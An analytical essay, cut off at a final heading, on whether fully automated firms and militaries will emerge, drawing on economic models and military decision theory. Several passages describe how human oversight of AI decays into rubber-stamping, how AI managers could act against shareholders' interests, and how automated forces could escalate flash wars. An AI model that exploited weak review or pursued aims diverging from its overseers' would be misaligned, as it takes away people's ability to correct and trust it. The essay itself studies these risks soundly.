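# Will fully automated firms and militaries emerge and route their decisions through AI?

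## What a fully automated firm or military would be

A fully automated organisation is a firm or military unit in which AI systems do all the work and management, and people are at most owners, board members or political overseers. Such organisations would depend on AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as email, code or a bank account. Some writers expect agents to take over whole companies and parts of armed forces, while others expect organisations to adopt them slowly and keep people in the decisive roles.

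In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the essayist and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) forecasts companies whose workers and managers are all AIs. Their main advantage would be that they could copy an excellent AI engineer or boss as many times as their computing power allowed. Patel imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, so that every product strategy and code review comes from one mind. He argues that such firms would grow and improve faster than human ones, and that markets would select for them. He is 25% sure that this picture is roughly right, assuming AI that can do basically anything a person can do, and gives no date. MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, expect AI systems to run fully automated organisations,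 potentially including the military.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will be adopted slowly. They distinguish the invention of AI methods from diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use, which they expect to take decades. They compare AI to electricity, which brought factory owners little benefit for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, until the owners rebuilt their plants around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control and to spend a growing share of their work telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it. They expect market pressure to help, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good for business. They call this the median outcome but don't give it a probability.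 They exclude military AI because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics, so a forecast of slow adoption by armed forces needs separate evidence.

Whether organisations without people will exist is a separate question from whether organisations with many people will route their decisions through AI. An organisation routes a decision through AI when it lets an AI system choose the action, or choose the options from which a person picks. The two camps disagree less about routing than they appear to. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, and Narayanan discuss a world in which people are "CEOs on paper" and must let an AI make every decision because every rival does the same. Cotra expected Narayanan to doubt this, but he replied that "we're definitely headed for that world", gradually and over decades, and noted that no company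 could now compete without the internet. He thinks nobody can yet reason usefully about a company run entirely by AI.

### A four-step scale

The scale below grades single decisions by what a person must or may do before the action happens. The purchasing department is hypothetical. The military systems come from *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the very different things called military AI.

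| Step | Purchasing department | Armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI advises | Software ranks three suppliers; a manager picks one and places the order | Lavender, an Israeli system, ranks people by the threat it infers |
| 2. AI acts after approval (human in the loop) | An agent drafts each order and sends it once a manager approves | Gospel, also Israeli, proposes a building; its coordinates go to a weapon once an operator approves |
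| 3. AI acts under a human veto (human on the loop) | An agent places orders by itself; a manager watches and can cancel | Centaur, German software, flies a fighter in mock combat with a human supervisor on board |
| 4. No person is in the decision path | An agent orders and pays; nobody watches single orders | Harpy, an Israeli missile, picks out and attacks a radar by itself |

At the first step the software is a decision-support system, which analyses information and recommends actions but does not carry them out. Such systems date from the 1970s. Lavender scores people on their calls and messages, their social-media connections and how often they move house, and flags those with the highest scores for possible lethal action. Public knowledge of it comes mainly from reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Gospel does similar work for buildings, bridges and tunnels, and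 on its own it is also decision support. It belongs at the second step because of what follows the recommendation, where, by Israel's own account, an operator must approve every strike. Centaur, made by the firm Helsing, reportedly had full control of a Saab Gripen-E in a test against a second Gripen flown by a pilot.

A drone's level of autonomy can change mid-flight. The manufacturer TAF Drones sells a module, designed for the heavy jamming in Ukraine, that keeps a drone on target after it loses the link to its operator, who can then no longer veto its actions.

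A higher step on the scale also doesn't always mean that people have decided less. Before a Harpy launches, its operators have chosen where it will go and what kind of target it may attack. An officer working through a Lavender list, three steps lower, may have decided only whether to object. Wood and colleagues similarly argue that target recommendations let people offload the choice of who might live or die, and that weapons which fire by themselves raise this problem less. The scale records who is allowed to act, so we need a different concept to describe who decides.

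### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the official right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over the decision. Real authority may lie with whoever holds the information.

In their model, a manager and a subordinate each try to find out how good the available projects are. The manager succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. Some projects are disastrous, so a manager who has learned nothing will not choose one herself. She approves what an informed subordinate proposes, provided their interests overlap enough. The subordinate therefore decides in a share (1 − *E*) × *e* of cases, even though the manager keeps the right to decide in all of them. That share is 9% if each succeeds nine times in ten, and it rises to 81%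 if the manager's success rate falls to one in ten.

If the subordinate is an AI system, an organisation can route nearly all its decisions through AI while a human still signs each one. But Aghion and Tirole assume that a manager knows roughly how closely her subordinate's interests match her own, which may not be true of someone in charge of AI agents.

Human organisations have long lived with this gap. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), point out that bureaucracies and markets work by compressing a complex world into summaries that drop most of the detail. They expect AI to mesh with these older institutions, solving some of their problems and worsening others, and they consider it a myth that AI will dissolve them. They may well be right, but real authority could still move to whoever writes the summaries, because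 the summaries shape the decisions. The human Pichai, as Patel notes, already runs Google on filtered reports and dashboards. Patel's automated firm is the extreme case, with AI managers who know everything and shareholders who know "roughly nothing".

### How much checking a signature involves

Human approval can become meaningless simply because there are too many proposals to review. Ten reviewers working eight hours a day without breaks have 4,800 minutes between them. If AI agents send them 1,000 proposals a day, they can spend 4.8 minutes on each. If the agents send 10,000, they can spend about 29 seconds. Suppose a reviewer needs five minutes to learn enough to disagree for a good reason. The team can then properly examine 960 proposals a day, which is 96% of 1,000 but under 10% of 10,000. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, *E* has fallen by a factor of ten, even though the reviewers still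 sign every proposal.

The firm could hire ninety more reviewers, but it would spend much of what it saved by using agents. Or it could have the ten reviewers study only the most important proposals, as busy managers already do. But someone has to choose those proposals, and if an AI system does it, the system determines which decisions people review.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that, in most settings, a rule that a person must approve every action either becomes a rubber stamp or loses out to a less safe competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring that brings in a person when a system behaves unexpectedly, and circuit breakers that stop it at a preset limit. Most of these controls belong at step three of the scale or beyond. The best-known sceptics of rapid automation are therefore not defending the human in the loop, and it is a misreading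 to count approval rules as evidence for their forecast.

Even reviewers with plenty of time can be affected by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Wood and colleagues add that the way a system presents its recommendations can predispose people to accept them, even when a person formally has full authority over the decision.

An outsider who wanted to know whether a review process was real could start with the override rate, the share of proposals that reviewers reject or change. A rate near zero could mean that the AI system is excellent or that the reviewers are idle, so the outsider also needs to know how many proposals are bad. If 5% of proposals are bad and reviewers stop 0.5% of all proposals, at least nine in ten bad proposals get through. The organisation could measure how many get through by planting known bad proposals in the queue.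 Time per decision can also show that a review was too short to be real. Some decisions are easy, but nobody can read a supply contract in 29 seconds. Access to independent information probably matters most, because a reviewer who sees only the AI system's own summary can check little beyond whether the summary is consistent, however long she takes.

### Why it matters who decides

MacAskill and Davidson expect AI systems to take part in almost all of the world's most important decisions, even where people remain partly involved. They write about AI character, meaning an AI system's stable dispositions, such as how obedient or honest it is. To argue that it matters, they cite cases in which individuals' dispositions had large effects. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, on duty in the Soviet Union, received a satellite alert of an American missile launch. Protocol required him to report it, but he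 correctly judged it a false alarm and did not. In 1991 the leaders of a Soviet coup ordered the Alpha Group special forces to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin and the democratic opposition were sheltering. The commanders refused and the coup collapsed.

Those cases matter for organisations without people because a fully automated unit has no Petrov and no reluctant commander. Its response to a monstrous order or a false alarm depends only on what its developers trained its AI systems to do. MacAskill and Davidson also imagine AI systems as the closest advisers to Gorbachev when he refused to use force to hold the Soviet Union together, and to Churchill when he refused to negotiate with Hitler. These cases do not require an automated organisation. The leader keeps every formal power, but the adviser could still have changed the outcome.

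The main counterargument, which MacAskill and Davidson raise themselves, is that competition and human instructions will leave AI character little room to matter. Their example is how an AI company divides its computing power between making its systems more capable and making them reliably do what people intend. AI advice might nudge that choice, but humans would still make it, "probably even in an otherwise fully automated company", and market forces and the leaders' priorities would influence it far more. People who see only a small part of what their AI systems do could still set the direction, as the heads of large companies do today. MacAskill and Davidson reply that these constraints are loose. People often hand over a task before they know quite what they want, and constitutional crises are so rare that market competition never tests how AI systems behave in them.

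The computing-power example supports the sceptic well because it is a single large choice that a person can study for months. It gets weaker as the choice depends more on facts that only AI systems have gathered, such as how well the safety work is going. People could plausibly still make a few choices at the top of a very automated organisation, but we could infer little from that about who controls the rest.

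### What would count for and against each forecast

Cotra distinguishes the point at which AI has replaced every job from the first case with explosive consequences. Full replacement depends on the slowest adopters, in fields such as medicine and law, while she worries about where the first explosive case will occur. If one company without staff survived for years against ordinary competitors, it would show that such firms can exist, but not how common they will be.

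Patel's forecast would gain support if companies grew while their human managers disappeared, and more if rivals then had to copy them. A trial in which an AI agent runs a shop supports the forecast to the extent that people don't step in to rescue the agent. Firms that dismiss their managers, lose money and hire people back would count against it. So would a finding that copied talent gives no lasting advantage. Narayanan suspects it doesn't, because if an AI system is good at running a company, every competitor can have a copy too.

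The slow forecast can be checked against how many work hours involve AI and how high the stakes of that work are. By August 2024, according to a study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. They consider the adoption rate of new applications a key indicator, and rapid adoption in high-stakes work would be evidence against their forecast. Narayanan told Cotra that he would change his mind if an agent could reliably shop or plan a wedding, even if it were too slow and expensive to sell, or if skills learned in games were proven to carry over to open-ended tasks. He would also change his mind if records from inside AI companies showed that staff defer to AI systems across broad areas, with the systems working at the level of a team leader, managing procurement and handling large sums of money.

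Armed forces need their own tests. Units that plan and fight whole missions at steps three and four would support the automation forecast. A change in who may authorise force would be stronger evidence than a Pentagon programme to build agents. If commanders keep the power of approval, and still spend considerable time on it when the enemy is moving faster, that would be evidence against the forecast.

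If executives and officers use AI advice heavily but all still have their jobs, that is consistent with both forecasts and does not help decide between them. It is evidence only about whether decisions are routed through AI, and only when combined with figures on how often people overrule the advice and what other information they had.

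## Economic theory: copied workers against human bottlenecks

The economic case for firms without people rests on the fact that a company can copy software but not employees. Economists who expect slower change emphasize that tasks depend on one another. A firm that speeds up nine tenths of its work may gain little while people still do the rest at the old pace.

### What copying would do to a firm

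Companies grow slowly partly because good people are hard to find and take years to train. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel asks what would happen without that limit. A firm could make thousands of copies of its best AI engineer. Because the cost of training would be spread over all the copies, the firm could afford to give that engineer several doctorates' worth of expertise and a close knowledge of every system it owns. Patel thinks firms would copy whole teams as well. Early SpaceX had a mix of people who happened to work well together, and a firm with an AI equivalent could put copies of that team on a thousand projects at once.

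Patel then imagines a central model, "mega-Sundar", that sends out specialised copies of itself and pools what they learn, either from written summaries or more directly, such as by editing the numerical weights that store a model's knowledge. At an ordinary company, a salesperson who notices why customers are leaving may never get the news past two layers of managers, whereas in Patel's firm every copy would soon know. He expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again", and supports this mainly with analogies, such as Tesla's driving software, which learns from the records of millions of drivers. But he suggests in a footnote that making copies communicate in words might be useful, because it forces them to compress what they know into an insight.

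A firm could also use more computing power for its most important decisions. Patel suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for its AI chief executive. That would pay for millions of hours of planning, in which the AI could simulate how the FTC, an American competition regulator, would react if Google bought eBay, and then try a thousand alternatives. The top job, which people often assume is the safest from automation, would use the most computing power in Patel's firm because its decisions are worth the most.

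But extra thinking helps only as far as the simulation resembles the world. A chess program can check its plans against the rules of chess, but nobody has a comparable set of rules for predicting what the FTC will do. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that new knowledge about societies will probably require dealing with people, or even experimenting on them, which limits how fast anyone can acquire it.

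Patel takes the last part of his argument, about evolution, from the essayist Gwern Branwen. Gwern asks why the best companies don't clone themselves until their descendants run every industry. Companies vary, and markets select against the worse ones, but Gwern thinks companies can't evolve this way because they can't reproduce. Nobody can copy the people who make up a company, so a new branch inherits the logo and the handbook but little of what made the original good.

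The market share that the best-run firms can gain depends heavily on how well they copy what makes them good as they expand. If they start with 1% of a market and double in size relative to everyone else in each round of expansion, they hold 56% after seven rounds. If each expansion instead dilutes their advantage, so that they gain 100% on their rivals in the first round, 50% in the next, then 25%, and so on, their share never reaches 5%. Human firms look more like the diluted case. A firm with AI managers could come much closer to the undiluted case because it could copy them exactly, although it couldn't copy its customers, licences or reputation. Copying also spreads mistakes, so if an AI manager misjudges a certain kind of borrower, every copy will too.

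Patel estimates how large such firms would become using the work of the economist Ronald Coase, who explained companies as a way to save on transaction costs, such as those of finding and hiring someone new for every job. The less it costs to coordinate work inside a company, the larger the company can profitably grow. Patel concludes that AI firms will probably be much larger than today's, since they could copy the workers they need and avoid another company's markup. This conclusion is less certain than it seems, because AI agents could also reduce the cost of finding suppliers, drafting contracts and checking deliveries. If the cost of dealing with outsiders falls faster than the cost of coordination inside the firm, firms should shrink. Patel also doesn't think that one company must take over the whole economy. Following Gwern, he argues that internal planning needs an outside test, which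 profits and losses provide, and that a firm can grow so large that its plans no longer match market demand.

A principal-agent problem arises when someone who acts on another's behalf has different aims and better information. Patel, who gives this picture only a 25% chance, says that this problem would vanish inside the firm, because the AI staff would all work for the bottom line, but would intensify between the AI managers and the outside shareholders. Patel is assuming that the staff would work for the bottom line. Copies of one model would presumably share aims with each other, but copying doesn't give them the shareholders' aims. Shareholders could hire their own AI auditors, but would then have to decide whether to trust them. Investors who took this problem seriously might pay for human managers even if they were slower, so markets may not select for firms with no people as quickly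 as Patel expects.

### What a copy costs

Patel writes that once a firm has one AI worker, "the marginal copy costs pennies". That is plausible for making the copy, but running it costs more, as he acknowledges when he says the cost of filling a role will become the cost of the computing it uses.

Companies that sell access to AI models usually charge by the token, a chunk of text that averages a little less than a word. Suppose a model costs $4 per million tokens it reads and $20 per million it writes, and an agent reads 50 million and writes 5 million in a working day. The agent then costs $200 a day for reading and $100 for writing, or $75,000 over 250 working days.

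Prices differ widely between models and can change within months. At $1 and $5 per million tokens, the same agent costs $18,750 a year, and at $10 and $50 it costs $187,500. Much of what agents read is text they have read before, such as their instructions and their own earlier steps, and sellers often discount repeated text. If 40 of the 50 million tokens were repeats at a tenth of the price, the original bill would fall from $300 to $156 a day, or $39,000 a year.

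On these assumptions, a copy costs about as much as an employee. Patel's opening example is a Google with a million AI software engineers, which at $75,000 each would cost $75 billion a year. At that price, copies may save nothing on routine office work. But copies of the rare talent Patel has in mind would be a bargain even at ten times the price, because no company can hire a second Jeff Dean, one of Google's most celebrated engineers.

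The calculation leaves out the cost of making the work usable. If half of an agent's days produce nothing of value, each good day costs $600. A reviewer who earns $150,000 a year adds $15,000 to the cost of each agent if she can oversee ten, but if she can oversee only two, she adds $75,000, which doubles the cost of each. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies this reasoning to the whole economy and argues that the true limit on growth is the cost of human verification, which most models of advanced AI leave out.

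The price of computing power is also missing. It would rise if every company tried to run a million AI engineers at once, so a firm with a brilliant AI engineer might be able to afford very few copies. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a model of AI research, better efficiency has the same role as population growth in ordinary growth theory, because it determines how many automated researchers can work at the same time.

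### When one bad step ruins the job

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded after a single rubber seal, an O-ring, failed. Seven years later, as The Scaffold's *The work that remains* recounts, the economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production on the same idea. In many kinds of work, he argued, the qualities of the separate steps multiply:

output = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

If a job has 20 steps and an error in any one ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the job 82% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the job only 36% of the time, and to succeed nine times in ten it needs about 99.5% per step. A human checker can therefore help a great deal. If she catches four out of five errors, she raises the success rate for each step from 95% to 99%, and for the whole job from 36% to 82%. But where the AI system gets each step right 99% of the time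 and the person only 95%, the same calculation is a reason to remove the person from the process.

The calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that failed steps can't be repaired. In her interview with Narayanan, Cotra suggested that AI systems may lack just one or two key abilities, such as noticing and correcting their own errors, and might become reliable without a long wait once they have them. Narayanan agreed that a long wait wasn't logically necessary, but he thought it was the most likely outcome.

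In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to machine-learning researchers, he later described tests of models that three leading companies released over roughly two years. The models' accuracy rose sharply, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability here covers how consistent an agent is, how well it handles small changes, whether it can tell that it has failed, and whether anyone can undo the damage. Ordinary accuracy scores don't distinguish an agent that succeeds on the same 70% of tasks every time from one that fails unpredictably on any task three times in ten. A firm can give the first agent the tasks it reliably completes and keep the rest for people, but the second is close to useless without a checker.

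*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds a worker with a fixed number of hours to Kremer's model, in which the qualities of the tasks are multiplied together. When a machine takes over one of her tasks, she spends the freed time on the others and does them better. Suppose she has eight hours for two tasks, and the quality of each equals the hours she spends on it. Four hours on each gives 4 × 4 = 16. The firm should use a machine that does one task at quality 3, even though she does it better, because she can then spend all eight hours on the other task, which gives 3 × 8 = 24. Replacing her on that task with a machine of the same quality would cut the result to 3 × 3 = 9. A machine would have to do the second task at quality 8, twice her original standard, before the firm should replace her.

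Gans and Goldfarb find that labour income can rise under partial automation, because machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. This is probably the best economic reason to expect a few people to remain in highly automated firms. The argument is weaker if extra time stops improving the work. An executive who has spent a week on a decision may decide no better after a month. They also show that a firm may need to automate several tasks together or none of them, so automation can stay limited for a long time and then increase suddenly, even while machines improve smoothly.

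AI can also replace a person at a task she does better. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026) study work as a sequence of steps in which AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as a chain. Suppose a job has three steps, and AI does the first and last for $1 each. The middle step costs $4 if a person does it and $6 if AI does it, including the cost of the AI's extra mistakes. If each handover between person and machine costs $2 in explaining and checking, the job costs $10 with the person and $8 with AI alone. In data on existing automation, they also find that AI is more likely to carry out a step when it carries out the neighbouring ones. A manager who approves an action halfway through an automated process breaks such a chain, which adds handover costs for her firm even when her judgement is better than the AI's.

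### How much the last human tasks hold back

Suppose a firm's product takes 100 hours of human work, and AI takes over 90 hours of that work and does it instantly and for free. If the firm retrains all its staff for the remaining ten hours, it can make ten times as many products. Improving the AI at the work it already does cannot raise output further. If people keep only one hour, the limit is 100 times. In general, output can grow by at most a factor of 1 divided by the share of the work that people keep.

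The same formula explains why automation can disappoint for years and why the pressure to finish it grows. Cutting human work from 100 hours to 99 raises the ceiling on output by 1%, while cutting it from two hours to one doubles the ceiling. A firm that can sell the extra output therefore has a strong incentive to eliminate its last human hour. If that hour is spent rewiring a building, someone has to invent a robot first, but if it is spent approving orders, the firm can stop requiring approval right away unless a law or an insurer insists on it.

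The ceiling is tenfold when the firm needs its tasks in fixed proportions. Economists measure how easily one task can substitute for another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, the proportions are fixed. Between 0 and 1, more of one task partly makes up for less of another, but every task remains essential. At 1 or above, unlimited output on one task is enough to make total output unlimited. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the ceiling is proportional to (1/*h*)^(1/(1 − σ)), where *h* is the share of tasks that people keep.

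*Past Automation and Future A.I*, a preliminary paper by Jones and Tonetti (2026), uses σ = 0.3 to estimate how much output would grow if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks account for a share *s* of costs, output grows by a factor of (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)). Jones and Tonetti apply this to a third of American GDP, a rough stand-in for everything people do at a computer, and find that infinite productivity there would raise GDP by only 18%. Infinite productivity at everything software does now, about 2% of GDP, would add less than 2%.

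The table applies both formulas to the same three cases, on the assumption that shares of tasks and shares of costs start out equal.

| Share of the work that people keep | Fixed proportions, staff retrained | σ = 0.3, staff retrained | σ = 0.3, nobody changes jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 2 times | 2.7 times | 1.3 times |
| One tenth | 10 times | 27 times | 2.7 times |
| One hundredth | 100 times | 720 times | 7.2 times |

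How freely people can move between tasks matters about as much as how good the AI is. A company can't quickly retrain its accountants as merger negotiators, so the right-hand column may be more realistic in the short run.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the long run, with AI helping to produce new ideas. If machines keep improving as they have across American private business, economic growth rises from about 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes in the model become infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential task. Incomes become infinite only once machines take over the last "weak links", Jones and Tonetti's term for the tasks that hold everything else back.

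In the slower simulation, the path where machines eventually do everything and the path where people keep a few tasks forever are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Several decades of modest growth would therefore be very weak evidence about whether people will keep those tasks.

The historical data behind these simulations are shaky. Jones and Tonetti estimated how fast each industry had automated by having ChatGPT list its tasks and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in a given year. At the resulting rate, machines in private business improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. When Jones and Tonetti halve the rate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. The assumed timing of future automation matters just as much. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor calls much of Jones's thinking sensible but expects automation far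 earlier, with growth of at least 30% by 2040.

Full automation could also be slow to finish. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which machines learn new tasks from data. Even when the machines eventually learn every task, the share of tasks left to people shrinks as a power law, so each halving takes longer than the last. For example, if the share equalled 1 divided by the number of years elapsed, it would take ten years to fall from a tenth to a twentieth, and another twenty to fall to a fortieth.

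Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives deciding as an example of work that remains for people. Computers invert matrices quickly, but people still choose which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. If he is right, decisions would be among the last tasks AI takes over. Patel expects firms to devote large amounts of computing power to those decisions. Neither has evidence that settles the question, and the answer could easily differ between approving a routine purchase and choosing a company's next market.

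Most of these models describe whole economies, and a single firm can avoid human bottlenecks more easily. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades include comforting a patient with dementia, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten and negotiating a delicate business deal. A software company has no patients to comfort, and it can hire an outside electrician. An economy full of human bottlenecks could therefore contain some companies that have no human staff and buy the human work they need from outside.

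### Why adoption could take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor argue, without relying on a production function, that change will be slow because each stage between a new AI method and its economic effects has its own speed limit. Developers must turn the method into products, people must change how they work, and organisations must reorganise around it, as factories did around electricity. The last stage is the slowest. In his 2026 keynote, Narayanan says that it takes decades and has not really started, even in software engineering, where people adopted AI agents early.

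Part of the delay comes from how AI systems learn. A game-playing program can practise against itself for a few hours and beat everyone, but self-driving cars took over two decades because safety limited how much developers could expand each round of practice on real roads. Much of what an organisation knows also isn't written down, so AI systems may have to learn it on the job, perhaps separately in each company, since companies don't like to share their data. Patel's merging would help within one firm, especially a large one with plenty of experience to merge, but it wouldn't help a hospital whose AI supplier isn't allowed to pool its records with another hospital's.

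Narayanan and Kapoor point to about 50 high-stakes applications in which organisations act on software's predictions of what individuals will do, for instance in criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most use simple statistical methods that are decades old. The medical-software company Epic built a more complex tool to detect sepsis, but it missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to make.

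This is good evidence that new methods spread slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, but much weaker evidence that organisations are slow to hand over decisions. They can route decisions through software that is old, simple and not very good. By Narayanan and Kapoor's own account, the 50 kinds of application have multiplied, and courts and insurers evidently let formulas influence what happens to people before modern AI. Epic's tool reached hospitals before anyone had caught its flaw.

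Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people's work to shift. As machines make a task cheap, its value falls and people turn to tasks that machines can't yet do, so the jobs AI would have to master keep changing. In the AI as Normal Technology keynote, Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes understanding the code well enough to answer for it. AI is speeding up only the coding, which was perhaps a third of the work. Even if coding took no time, the other two-thirds would take as long as before, so output would rise by at most half. Narayanan compares the knowledge worker of the future to a crane operator, who does none of the lifting but stays in control. He argues that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, handling high stakes, and working without people.

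Critics often reply that none of this makes AI ordinary. oliviahelens's *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a response on the forum LessWrong, accepts that effects may arrive gradually at first but calls it a non sequitur to conclude that AI will therefore resemble past technologies. It also concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* points out that before ChatGPT most people would have considered "decades" quite fast. Neither reply disputes much of the near-term forecast.

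Cotra raises a more fundamental objection in the Cotra and Narayanan interview, where she disputes the claim that AI must learn from slow contact with customers. She worries that AI companies will put little effort into products and use their systems mainly to speed up their own research, training them through simulations and internal use. The resulting system could learn an unfamiliar job from few examples, and the outside world would have had little warning. Narayanan thinks this unlikely because he believes much of the learning has to happen through real use, but he agrees that it is a key point of disagreement. In the keynote he says his framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, breaks the pattern. He takes that possibility seriously but still thinks no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

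Habits, old buildings and established job descriptions slow down existing organisations, and a company that started with AI agents would have none of them. It would still depend on customers, suppliers and regulators who work at human speed, but it wouldn't have to persuade middle managers to redesign their own jobs. If such companies took business from the old ones, AI could spread through an industry faster than any single company adapted.

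### What Narayanan concedes about chief executives

Narayanan agreed that companies are headed for a world of "CEOs on paper", even for the largest decisions. Cotra asked him whether executives would have to "defer high-level strategy to AI", and he agreed but said he wasn't sure it was a safety risk.

Narayanan endorsed Cotra's scenario, in which a chief executive has only her title left, but his explanation described something less drastic. He compared AI to the internet, which doesn't choose anyone's strategy. He added that as AI takes over tasks, jobs shift towards what it can't yet do, so what it means to run a company will keep changing. On that account, a chief executive always has something left to decide. Because his explanation doesn't match the scenario he endorsed, it would be a mistake to treat his reply as a precise forecast.

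Even on the milder reading, Narayanan accepts that competition could push companies into relying on AI for decisions at the top, which is close to the mechanism behind Patel's selection argument. He concedes nothing about how fast this would happen. He also doubts that a copied AI could give any company an edge, but companies may have to use a tool that all their rivals have, even if it gives them no advantage. Patel expects the edge to come from private data and designs once talent is cheap to copy.

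The concession is hard to square with the comparison to a crane operator, who can see the load and knows where it should go. A chief executive who must accept her AI's strategy to survive has much weaker control. Both descriptions can be right if the first applies now and the second applies decades from now. Narayanan says in the keynote that AI is not reducing the work of deciding what to build, and may even be expanding it. If product managers began to spend less time on that work because an AI system had already drawn up the plan, that would be an early sign of a shift toward the weaker form of control.

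## Theories of automated war: speed against judgement

Customers and competitors test a company every day, but most armed forces go years without fighting an equally strong opponent, so they have to guess what the next enemy will do. The usual argument for automating armed forces is that this enemy may be faster. Sceptics reply that speed doesn't address what makes most military decisions hard.

### The decision cycle

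The American military theorist John Boyd described fighting as a repeated cycle, often called the OODA loop, in which each side observes, orients, decides and acts. For example, a ship's crew observes a radar contact, orients by working out that it is probably a missile, decides to shoot, and acts by launching an interceptor. The crew then observes the result, and the cycle starts again. A side that completes the cycle faster can act again while its enemy is still responding to a situation that has already changed.

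Suppose a ship detects a missile 25 kilometres away, approaching at 850 metres a second. The missile will arrive in about 29 seconds. If the radar needs eight seconds to confirm the detection and the crew must launch an interceptor at least nine seconds before impact, they have about 12 seconds to decide whether to fire. If four missiles arrive at once, an officer has about three seconds to decide on each.

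These figures are realistic. According to War on the Rocks' *Red Sky in Morning*, a Kalibr missile covers 20 nautical miles in 45 seconds, or roughly 820 metres a second, while the older Exocets that hit the USS Stark took almost two minutes. *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)*, a description of an American naval system, reports that crews have less than a minute to engage an anti-ship missile after detecting it. For decades, navies have had defences that fire automatically once a crew switches them on.

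Campaign planning is at the other extreme. Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026), a paper from a company that sells AI systems to the American military, says that planning a theatre-level operation can take two years. If a commander spends three days considering the finished plan, skipping that step would save 0.4% of the time. But if AI agents drafted the plan in one day, that step would be the bottleneck, taking three quarters of the total time. Whether the delay matters depends on what the enemy can do in three days.

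Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that AI will not fundamentally change how long missiles take to fly or armies take to move, but that cyberspace has few such constraints. The table combines his estimates with the two examples above.

| Decision | Time available | What the speed argument supports |
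|---|---|---|
| Shooting down an incoming missile | Seconds | Automatic firing under rules that people set beforehand |
| Stopping a cyberattack | Seconds to minutes | Automatic defence |
| Judging whether a nuclear alert is real | Minutes | Faster checking, which leaves leaders longer to decide |
| Shelling a target seen by satellite | Hours now, perhaps minutes later | Faster handling of information, with growing pressure on human approval |
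| Continuing an exchange of missile salvos | Hours | Options prepared by software |
| Directing a ground invasion | Days to weeks | Faster staff work |
| Planning a campaign | Months to two years | Faster drafting |

In the nuclear case, speed is a reason to automate the early steps, to give a person more time to decide. Scharre suggests training an AI system to generate arguments that an alert is a false alarm, so that officers know what to check. He opposes using one to estimate the probability that an attack is under way.

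Scale AI compares decision advantage to a game of chess in which one player makes three moves for each of the other's. The comparison suits missile defence and cyberattacks, where acting takes little longer than deciding. It suits a land campaign much less well, because if a general issues three orders before her division has carried out the first, the later orders mostly replace the earlier ones.

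### Flash wars

In the 2010 "flash crash", trading programs reacted to one another's sales and drove share prices down. Scharre worries about a "flash war", in which automated forces escalate against each other faster than people can intervene. As Foreign Policy (2018) pointed out, stock markets now have circuit breakers that halt trading when a price moves too quickly, but battlefields have nothing similar.

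Suppose each side's system answers every attack with one 20% larger. After 24 replies, the attacks are about 80 times as large as the first. If each reply takes an hour, leaders have a day to stop the fighting before it reaches that point, but if each takes a second, they have less than half a minute. If each side instead answered with an attack 20% smaller, the fighting would fade away at any speed. The escalation in this example comes from a bad rule, and speed removes the chance to correct it. Replies can come within seconds in cyberspace, whereas a long-range missile might fly for 20 minutes, so a flash war seems much more plausible between computer networks than between distant armies.

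Human intervention doesn't always help. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law notes that it worsened the 2010 flash crash, because investors sold parts of their portfolios. Scharre wants to keep people in control because they can follow ambiguous orders, such as to defend themselves without starting a war. He is unsure whether AI systems would understand the consequences of their actions in the same way. Researchers have begun to test this in simulated crises.

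### Why rivals might both delegate

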